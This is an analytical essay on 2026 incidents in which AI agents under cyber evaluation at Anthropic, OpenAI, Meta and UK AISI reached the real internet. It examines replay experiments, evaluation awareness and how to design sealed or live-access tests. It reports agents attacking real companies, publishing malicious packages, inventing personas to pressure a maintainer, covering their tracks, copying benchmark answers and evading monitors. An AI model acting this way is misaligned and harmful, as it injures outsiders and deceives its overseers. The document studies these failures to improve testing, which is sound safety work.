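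In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that there was no internet, so they could arguably be excused for treating real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised that view, saying that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, and that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. The company also regretted making such firm claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

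The September view is more convincing. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. Opus 4.7's behaviour is even harder to excuse, because it recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. Anthropic had already reported this in July. The operational failure still mattered, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model chose to stop, but later replays suggested that it may have stopped by luck.

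Much less is public about Meta's case. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an unnamed company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service during a cybersecurity test, after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. Irregular told Pardesi, Sultan and Dey that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that a Meta spokesperson had promised "a full retrospective". The early reports don't explain what Meta had told the model or how the company found out about the breach.

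Meta's case therefore adds little evidence about how models behave, but it shows that one supplier's mistake can undermine tests at several developers, and that reports of the same problem from two companies may not be independent evidence.

### Internet access granted on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, from a comparison of a new cyber range (a simulated company network for hacking exercises) with an older one. The institute had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, instructions that hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

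Agents went beyond the scope of the test 19 times, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful.

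The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

The institute found out on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, criticised OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for similar gaps in monitoring, telling Osmonbekov she was surprised they hadn't been watching their agents in real time.

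In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the scope of the exercise. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but this can't be the full explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI's later account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), treats alignment failures as another contributing cause.

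### What happens to the scores

ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit the flaws it is given. If the agent copies a solution from Hugging Face, the score is void because it doesn't show whether the model could have exploited the flaw itself.

Suppose a model appears to solve 40 of 100 problems, but the evaluators find that it copied ten of the answers. Counting those ten as successes gives 40%, and counting them as failures gives 30%. Leaving them out gives 30 out of 90, or 33%, but this assumes that the copied problems were about as hard as the rest. An agent probably looks for answers mainly when it is stuck, so the true figure may well be closer to 30%. Without rerunning the ten problems in a sound sandbox, the evaluators can only say that the true figure is between 30% and 40%.

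The break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability, arguably stronger than a good ExploitGym score would have been. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in commercial software and got into a company that was defending itself. But a single episode doesn't give a success rate and can't be compared with another model's score.

The agents also tried to replace the software on an exercise's target with a version they controlled, which would have let them complete the task without exploiting the intended flaw. They planted the substitute, but OpenAI found no sign that any target ran it. They also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, so evaluators may have to treat later CyberGym results from these models with suspicion.

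A run against the wrong target is also void, but how much this matters depends on when the agent left its assigned target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success before it moved to the real company, so counting the run as a failure isn't very misleading. The research model's environment, by contrast, switched off the target partway through the run, and after that no agent could have scored above zero.

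Several of the agents reached outside the test environment after their task became impossible or appeared to be. This happened with the research model, the early Opus 4.6, some of the UK runs, and the OpenAI agents that began probing the package server in May. Most impossible tasks presumably don't lead an agent to attack a third party. But a broken task can invalidate the score and give the agent a reason to leave, so having a person check that each task is solvable makes a test more accurate and safer.

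The earlier calculations about 150 failed runs assumed that the runs were independent, and internet access makes that assumption much weaker. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential from the agents' message board. The score from such a run partly measures the skill of whichever agent found the credential. In the UK test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

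Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of the 43 UK runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate in that set-up would be about 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is greater because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Evaluators can't restore GitHub to a clean state between runs the way they can with a sandbox.

### Getting accounts and money

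Mythos 5's PyPI run is useful evidence about resource acquisition, though nobody designed it to test that. To publish its package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried email providers from about action 85 to action 300. Registering an address required a phone number, so it then spent about 260 more actions looking for one.

When it couldn't find a free number, the model tried to get money for one by using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then went back to email and found a free disposable address service that PyPI hadn't blocked. It published the package around action 1,400, more than 1,300 actions after settling on the plan.

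A score from a simulated sign-up is probably too high for an agent that starts with nothing. In a test like RepliBench's, which simulates emails and text messages, the agent may only have to fill in forms and copy codes. Getting an inbox was the hard part for Mythos 5, and it never got a phone number.

A simulation can also be too hard. It usually has one provider with one set of rules, whereas an agent on the internet can keep looking until it finds a careless provider. If each provider independently had a 1% chance of letting the agent in, an agent that tried 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of getting an account (1 − 0.99^100). Mythos 5 never got past the stricter checks, but it succeeded by finding a provider that didn't have them.

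The run also shows how much a limit on effort can affect a test's result. If Anthropic had stopped the run after 1,000 actions, the record would have shown that the model failed to publish anything.

The failure to get money is weaker evidence than it looks. The model tried only briefly and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It suggested that a payment service might have a button for simulating a payment, and at a checkout page it entered a card number that programmers use for testing. Both are reasonable to try in a mock shop but useless in a real one. An agent that had concluded the shop was real might have given up sooner or tried something more effective, such as fraud or paid work.

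OpenAI's agents avoided sign-ups almost entirely by using other people's accounts. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the other agents. Agents also used a stranger's account on another service to store files from July 9 to July 13. An identity check like the one in RepliBench does not stop an agent that takes over an existing account. However, the account's owner can cut the agent off. When OpenAI got in touch about the Hugging Face credentials it had found, two of them had already stopped working.

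None of these accounts describes an agent earning money or paying for a server. OpenAI's agents did run code on Hugging Face's machines, which gave them computing power, but all the evidence suggests they used it to look for test answers. It is also unclear whether those machines could have run a large model.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic's incidents come from seven runs and UK AISI's from ten. Investigators chose these runs because something had gone wrong in them, so they show what can happen but not how often. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful rate, because in most of them Claude probably had neither a hacking task nor an open network.

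All the incidents happened in exercises that told the agent to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the most extreme actions, but models can also try to cross boundaries in tasks that don't involve hacking. Mythos 5 did so in about 60% of runs in Anthropic's simulated-boundary tests, described in the last section, which used ordinary programming and data tasks.

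Because the tests lacked safeguards found in Anthropic's products, the incidents are better evidence about the models themselves than about the products customers use. Anthropic found that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the first three incidents. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

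In its first three incidents, Anthropic found no sign that a model had tried to exfiltrate itself or deliberately set out to escape. Its September assessment also found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. But in the UK test, Mythos 5 altered evidence of its actions and offered to work with other agents, so the absence of such behavior from a single run at Anthropic was weak evidence about the model.

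The same caution applies to self-exfiltration. Anthropic runs these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the weights were presumably out of reach. Copying them also wouldn't have helped an agent find a flag. Likewise, none of the agents in the UK test tried to break out of the sandbox, but they had little reason to because they already had internet access.

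## What the model believes about its surroundings

Mythos 5 attacked real people and companies while writing that they were part of a simulation. If a model acts on such beliefs, better mocks and stronger sandboxes won't be enough to make a contained test valid. The argument runs as follows:

1. Containment leaves signs that an agent can see.
2. Models notice these signs.
3. What a model does depends on what it believes about its surroundings.
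4. Therefore a model may behave differently in a contained test from how it would behave outside one.

Most people who make this argument worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that somebody is testing it. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave unusually well and look safer than it is. But it may also conclude that nothing around it is real and nobody can get hurt, in which case it may behave unusually badly and look more dangerous than it is.

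Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10% of the runs it believes are real, 40% of the runs it believes are a harmless simulation, and 1% of the runs it believes are a test of its conduct. If it holds these beliefs in 20%, 50% and 30% of runs respectively, it attacks in 22.3% of all runs. If it instead believes it is being tested in 80% of runs and holds each of the other two beliefs in 10%, it attacks in 5.8%. The model is the same in both cases, and neither overall rate matches the 10% that evaluators want to know.

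### Signs of containment

The first premise is the easiest to establish. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of the institute's sandboxes and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, they blocked all outside connections and left only an internal route to the language models.

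The agent worked out the institute's name from network settings and security certificates, and an employee's full name from a username. It also found a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used it to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research. The engineers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

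The engineers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows that the signs exist but not that a model busy with another task would look for them. Removing the signs may not help because, as AISI points out, an empty environment also hints that somebody is running a test. Evaluators could fill the sandbox with the files of an invented company, but those files would all have to be consistent with each other.

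Computer security has an older version of this problem. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do, but some malware first checks for signs of a sandbox, such as a machine that looks unused. If it finds them, it does nothing harmful, and the analyst may wrongly declare it clean. A language model could likewise appear safe in a test because it detected the sandbox.

Malware developers write their sandbox checks on purpose, and an analyst who finds one can read what it does. But a language model may pick up a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, and there is no line of code to find. Malware developers also have a reason to make their programs behave well when they detect a sandbox, whereas a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse.

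Models can also see signs of a simulation where there isn't one. After its assigned target shut down, Anthropic's research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It decided it was in a replica of the entire internet. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, presumably because its training data ended earlier.

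### How often models suspect something

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI measured suspicion in eight models. They generated 100 hacking exercises in which another language model simulated the whole environment, then used a model to search the eight models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion.

GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Most models raised the possibility in a majority of runs that services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except Astra stated more often that they were real.

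A model's suspicion that it is being tested for alignment is harder to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often during the run.

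They also behaved much better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect an alignment test, and never when it did, it would have to suspect one in about 98% of runs to bring its rate down to 1%. That is a lot to assume, so better alignment probably explains part of the improvement. But models don't write down all their reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

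Astra's 32% rate of trying to deliver malicious code may instead be too high, because it might have been more careful if it hadn't thought the results were fabricated. In UK AISI's pre-release simulation, described earlier, Astra went out of scope in only 12% of runs, so the rate also seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

The models' reasons for holding back also differed. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but this may have been due more to a lack of skill than to restraint.

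### Changing the evidence

A model's beliefs can correlate with its actions without causing them, so the third premise needs an experiment. Anthropic and UK AISI both used replays, in which researchers restore the record of a run up to a chosen point, edit what the model has seen and let it continue. A simulator usually supplies the results of the model's commands. If an edit changes what the model does, the edited detail affected its behavior.

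Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet. It took the results of the model's commands from the PyPI run, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions, treated the results as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%.

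Some of this gap is reasonable. The original prompt said there was no internet access, and the fresh copies saw each result without that context. Asking a model about realism also makes it consider the question. But the initial belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. If each result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent results multiply the odds that the internet is real by about a million.

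A model can avoid concluding that its surroundings are real by supposing, as the research model did, that the simulation is good enough to produce the same results as the real internet. No single result can refute that theory. The best argument against it is that nobody would build a copy of the whole internet for one hacking exercise.

Mythos 5's stated beliefs moved away from the evidence as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

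Anthropic then edited the record just before the model committed to its plan. With added evidence that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence.

Mythos 5 abandoned its original route for publishing the package only when Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, it never used the route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

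The third premise is therefore only partly true of Mythos 5. The model changed its behaviour when it was told outright that the target was real, but not when it only had strong evidence of this. The statement may also have hinted at the rules, since saying that a host is not a replica suggests that the difference matters.

A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect weakened within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last item in its context. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. The PyPI run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule in the opening prompt might have had little effect by the end.

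### Permission and realism

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in 89% of its answers when Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it said it was authorised to access the company's system. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

Anthropic replayed the run with the original record and with three edited versions:

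| What the model saw | Accessed the company's system | Did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 69% | 21% |
| Added record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Added banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Added note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, which is unsurprising because the model already believed it was. An evaluator who checked only whether the model thought its surroundings were real would have missed the effect of its beliefs about permission.

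The model rarely thought about permission unprompted and questioned it in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

Opus 4.7 assumed the company was in scope partly because it could reach the company's site from the exercise. In a properly sealed test, anything the agent can reach is usually in scope, because the evaluators put it there. A model with a lot of experience of sealed tests might well learn to treat access as permission, though Anthropic's replays don't show whether Opus 4.7 learned it that way.

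The early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked an outsider without believing it was in a simulation. None of its written reasoning described the environment as simulated, but in 87% of it the model treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Convincing a model that its surroundings are real is therefore not enough to make it behave as it would elsewhere, because it may still think the exercise permits the attack.

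Anthropic's research model was more sensitive to how real its surroundings seemed. It had stopped after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

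If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945^20). But if whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Letting the model give up was much more reliable. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of discovering its target was gone. This suggests the model attacked outsiders largely because it had no acceptable way to stop.

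### The UK replay

UK AISI researchers replayed the worst run from their own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In the original run, the model wrote that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it apparently still thought the developers were part of the test.

Long runs don't fit in a model's working memory, so the model periodically summarizes its record and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described people as personas, then inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was an uninvolved human and the internet was real. Mythos 5 then had 50 turns to continue in a simulated environment.

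With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking when it resumed the task, including in all 25 runs with 16 additions. With only 25 runs, the true attack rate could be as low as about 89%, but the additions showed no sign of reducing attacks. When the researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

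Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected an alignment test. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

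These replays begin when an attack is already under way, so they measure how readily a model stops rather than how likely it is to start. According to the additions, the model's surroundings were real, but in the replay they were simulated, so a model that noticed this had reason to disbelieve the additions. The researchers left Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

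### Where the belief may come from

The UK researchers also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers commonly use such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have provided this route. This argument is circular because it assumes the route was part of the exercise.

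All the invalid arguments favoured a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model arguing for that had plenty of valid arguments to use. Their finding that Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models is more persuasive, because it means a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistakes.

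Training may have encouraged models to assume that their surroundings are simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure will usually be right to guess that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable because the setting was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right, but acting on that assumption is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell when it has left a sandbox.

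This behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the training did not obviously reward it. Anthropic found no single cause, but it found that training on some impossible tasks helped. These tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

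### Simulating the incidents

Replays start from another run's history, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the 2026 incidents to see how models behave from the beginning. One was a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

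In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's 100 exercises, described above, tested similar behaviour and included four of the same models:

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's simulation | Malicious code delivered in UK AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
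| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both simulations. The ranking is more useful than any of the percentages, because the two simulations' rates for the two newest models differ by a factor of 30 or more. This is partly because Anthropic counted faking an identity, while UK AISI's column includes only attempts to deliver malicious code. The model running Anthropic's simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model used up its working memory before the end of most of its runs.

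Anthropic's simulation has a confound that is hard to remove, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only when they said that the environment was a simulation. A language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans, and some of them may have read that way.

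The models' reasoning is consistent with two explanations for why harmful runs contain statements about a simulation. The models may have attacked only because they correctly took their targets to be fake, and would have left real people alone. Or they may have been inclined to attack first and then looked for a reason to call their targets fake, which a model without that inclination wouldn't need.

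The replays support the second explanation for Mythos 5, because changing the evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. The explanation is less clear for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were also less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude this. The second difference suggests that their beliefs don't fully explain their improvement.

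Anthropic also built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It gave a model a task that the model couldn't complete honestly and told it that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. The model could get the flag only by breaking out through a simulated package server and attacking a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

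None of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, attacked Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. The simulated setting therefore didn't make every model act recklessly. The instruction about what counted may have helped prevent attacks, since it resembled the signs that permission was missing, which stopped Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested only its own models, so these results don't show what OpenAI's models would have done in the same simulation.

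### How far to trust stated beliefs

Most of this evidence depends on what models write or say about their beliefs, and Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent. In one test, it acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway.

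The second answer looks like an attempt to justify a decision the model had already made, and such answers were common. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

The research model's promises were also unreliable. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those responses it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

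Anthropic also looked for signs of belief inside the model, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written explanations. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's explanation suggested that the surroundings were real. The model may have had doubts it didn't express, but the explanations can contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive.

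Comparisons between conditions deserve more trust than a model's individual statements because they don't rely on the model's account of itself. In Opus 4.7's replays, for example, the model accessed the company's system in 69% of runs without the prohibition banner and 23% with it.

Evaluators have to decide how to count bad behaviour by a model that says it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes say the same thing in real settings. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic. Most of those cases presumably offer little chance to do harm, but a model that becomes reckless whenever it thinks it is in a simulation would sometimes be reckless during real tasks.

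Stated beliefs also explain why one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the PyPI run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. The same monitor would have caught the research model's attack only because the model noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it.

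## Sealed tests and tests with internet access

Most of the 2026 incidents could not have happened in sandboxes with no internet connection. But an agent that escaped would have to use the internet to find money and computers, so a test without internet access leaves out much of what evaluators want to measure.

The two sides of this argument have moved closer since the summer. Anthropic has taken its internal tests offline, and UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive has defended live access, has cut off the models it tests from the internet entirely, Semafor reports. The two sides still disagree about when evaluators should reconnect their tests and under what controls.

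### The case for sealing

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, these tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators check this before every test. If a test needs internet access, the evaluators have to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

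The main argument for this default is that evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's restraint in hacking tests, because the tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them thousands of times. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incident rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of causing at least one incident (1 − 0.9999^5,000), and ten such evaluations would together have about a 99% chance.

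A working network block reduces this risk however the model behaves. Anthropic admits that before July it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the agents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company considers much less severe than the summer's incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its browsing tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form belonged to a police department and that Claude filled it in with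 an invented tip.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just hacking tests, until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It had deliberately given some of these evaluations internet access so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

The new tools blocked every case in the October report, but this is weak evidence that they will catch the next one. Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, and it hasn't published how many there were. Even if the tools had blocked ten out of ten independent cases, they could still miss about a quarter of new ones.

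### The case for live access

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that evaluators have a responsibility to find out what models can do, and that this requires conditions as close as possible to the threat they are assessing. He thinks those conditions may include controlled access to the real internet for some models, according to 杨 in *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*.

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company break into a production database. The model had to research the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. A real attacker would do some of this research online. If the sandbox has no internet access, the evaluators must either supply the findings, which makes the test too easy, or leave out the step. Irregular therefore calls controlled internet access "at times critical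 for realistic evaluations".

The argument is strongest when the result will decide whether a developer releases a model. If a sealed test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model to millions of people, and the harm that the test avoided could happen later on a larger scale. The argument isn't wrong just because Irregular has a commercial interest in elaborate tests and left some of the models online by mistake.

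UK AISI has more practical reasons for giving agents internet access. It lets its hacking agents download tools, tests how agents respond to hostile content on the web, and has agents browse documentation, work with code repositories and use outside companies' tools.

Most of these needs don't require a live connection, though. Evaluators can install common hacking tools and save documentation in advance. A saved copy of a web page with hidden instructions can mislead an agent as well as the live page can. The case for a live connection is stronger for outside tools that compute a fresh answer to each request, because a saved copy can't do that. It is also stronger for open-ended attacks, where evaluators can't predict which tools the agent will need.

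After its incident, UK AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its evaluators must now justify internet access each time. The institute is also adding finer network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations, to its simulated company networks.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, is more cautious than Lahav. He told 杨 that models are already being tested on the internet, deliberately or not, and that the damage has been done. This is a good reason to prepare for more incidents, but it does little to justify connecting more tests to the internet.

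### Options between the two

Evaluators can choose among several kinds of network, each of which allows them to measure different parts of an escape.

| Network | Skills that evaluators can measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Breaking out of the sandbox, finding credentials, installing a copy on another machine in the test | A mistake or an unknown flaw leaves a way out; the agent lacks tools it would have elsewhere |
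| Simulated internet | Which accounts, payments and deceptions the agent tries | The agent recognises the simulation; the fake services are easier or stricter than real ones |
| Recorded pages | Searching, learning from documentation, ignoring hostile instructions | A missing page stops the agent or gives away the test; forms and logins don't work |
| Short list of permitted sites | Using a few real services, including passing their sign-up checks | The agent misuses a permitted site or reaches others through it |
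| Live access under supervision | The whole escape, including routes that the designers didn't foresee | The agent harms outsiders before anyone stops it; later runs find what earlier ones left behind |

Even a sandbox without a network usually has some link to the outside. OpenAI's agents got out in July through the internal server that supplied their software packages. Evaluators could remove that link by installing every package before the run, but they would have to guess which ones the agent would need, and a wrong guess would lower the agent's score.

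The invented companies in a simulated internet can accidentally share names with real ones. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed one little-known domain. In a handful of runs, the models attacked the real site, even though their instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulation. They couldn't have reached the real site if the sandbox had been sealed.

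Checking a name once isn't enough, because people register new domains all the time. Evaluators could instead use an address ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. That would be safe, but any competent agent would then know that the company is fake.

Recorded pages are useful for measuring research skills, and they are the safest way to let an agent read real material. They also make runs comparable, because every model sees the same pages. But an agent can't use them to open an account or send a message, so evaluators learn almost nothing from them about whether it could acquire resources.

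A list of permitted sites might not have prevented the UK incident, because the worst behaviour took place on GitHub, which would be on almost any list for a test that involves programming. Evaluators would have to let agents read from GitHub but stop them from posting, which finer network controls can do.

Reading isn't always harmless either. In one of Anthropic's October cases, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Agents can also get around the list if any route out of the sandbox doesn't go through it. When AISI put a relay between its OpenClaw agent and the institute's internal addresses to hide who was running the test, the agent bypassed the relay and connected directly to outside services.

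### Environments built from real work

Evaluators can also make a sealed test more realistic by building it from records of real work. For example, OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, and a language model judge could not easily distinguish the replays from the originals. The requests came from real employees, so nobody had to invent a plausible company.

This method can find problems that nobody planted, such as Astra's use of a token to read Slack messages without permission. A designer might never have thought to combine that token with a request to investigate duplicate notifications.

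Evaluators could estimate how often agents encounter gaps in their sandboxes by counting the gaps in a large sample of real tasks. Artificial tests don't provide this number. Anthropic's Siren test, for example, measures how often an agent misuses a gap.

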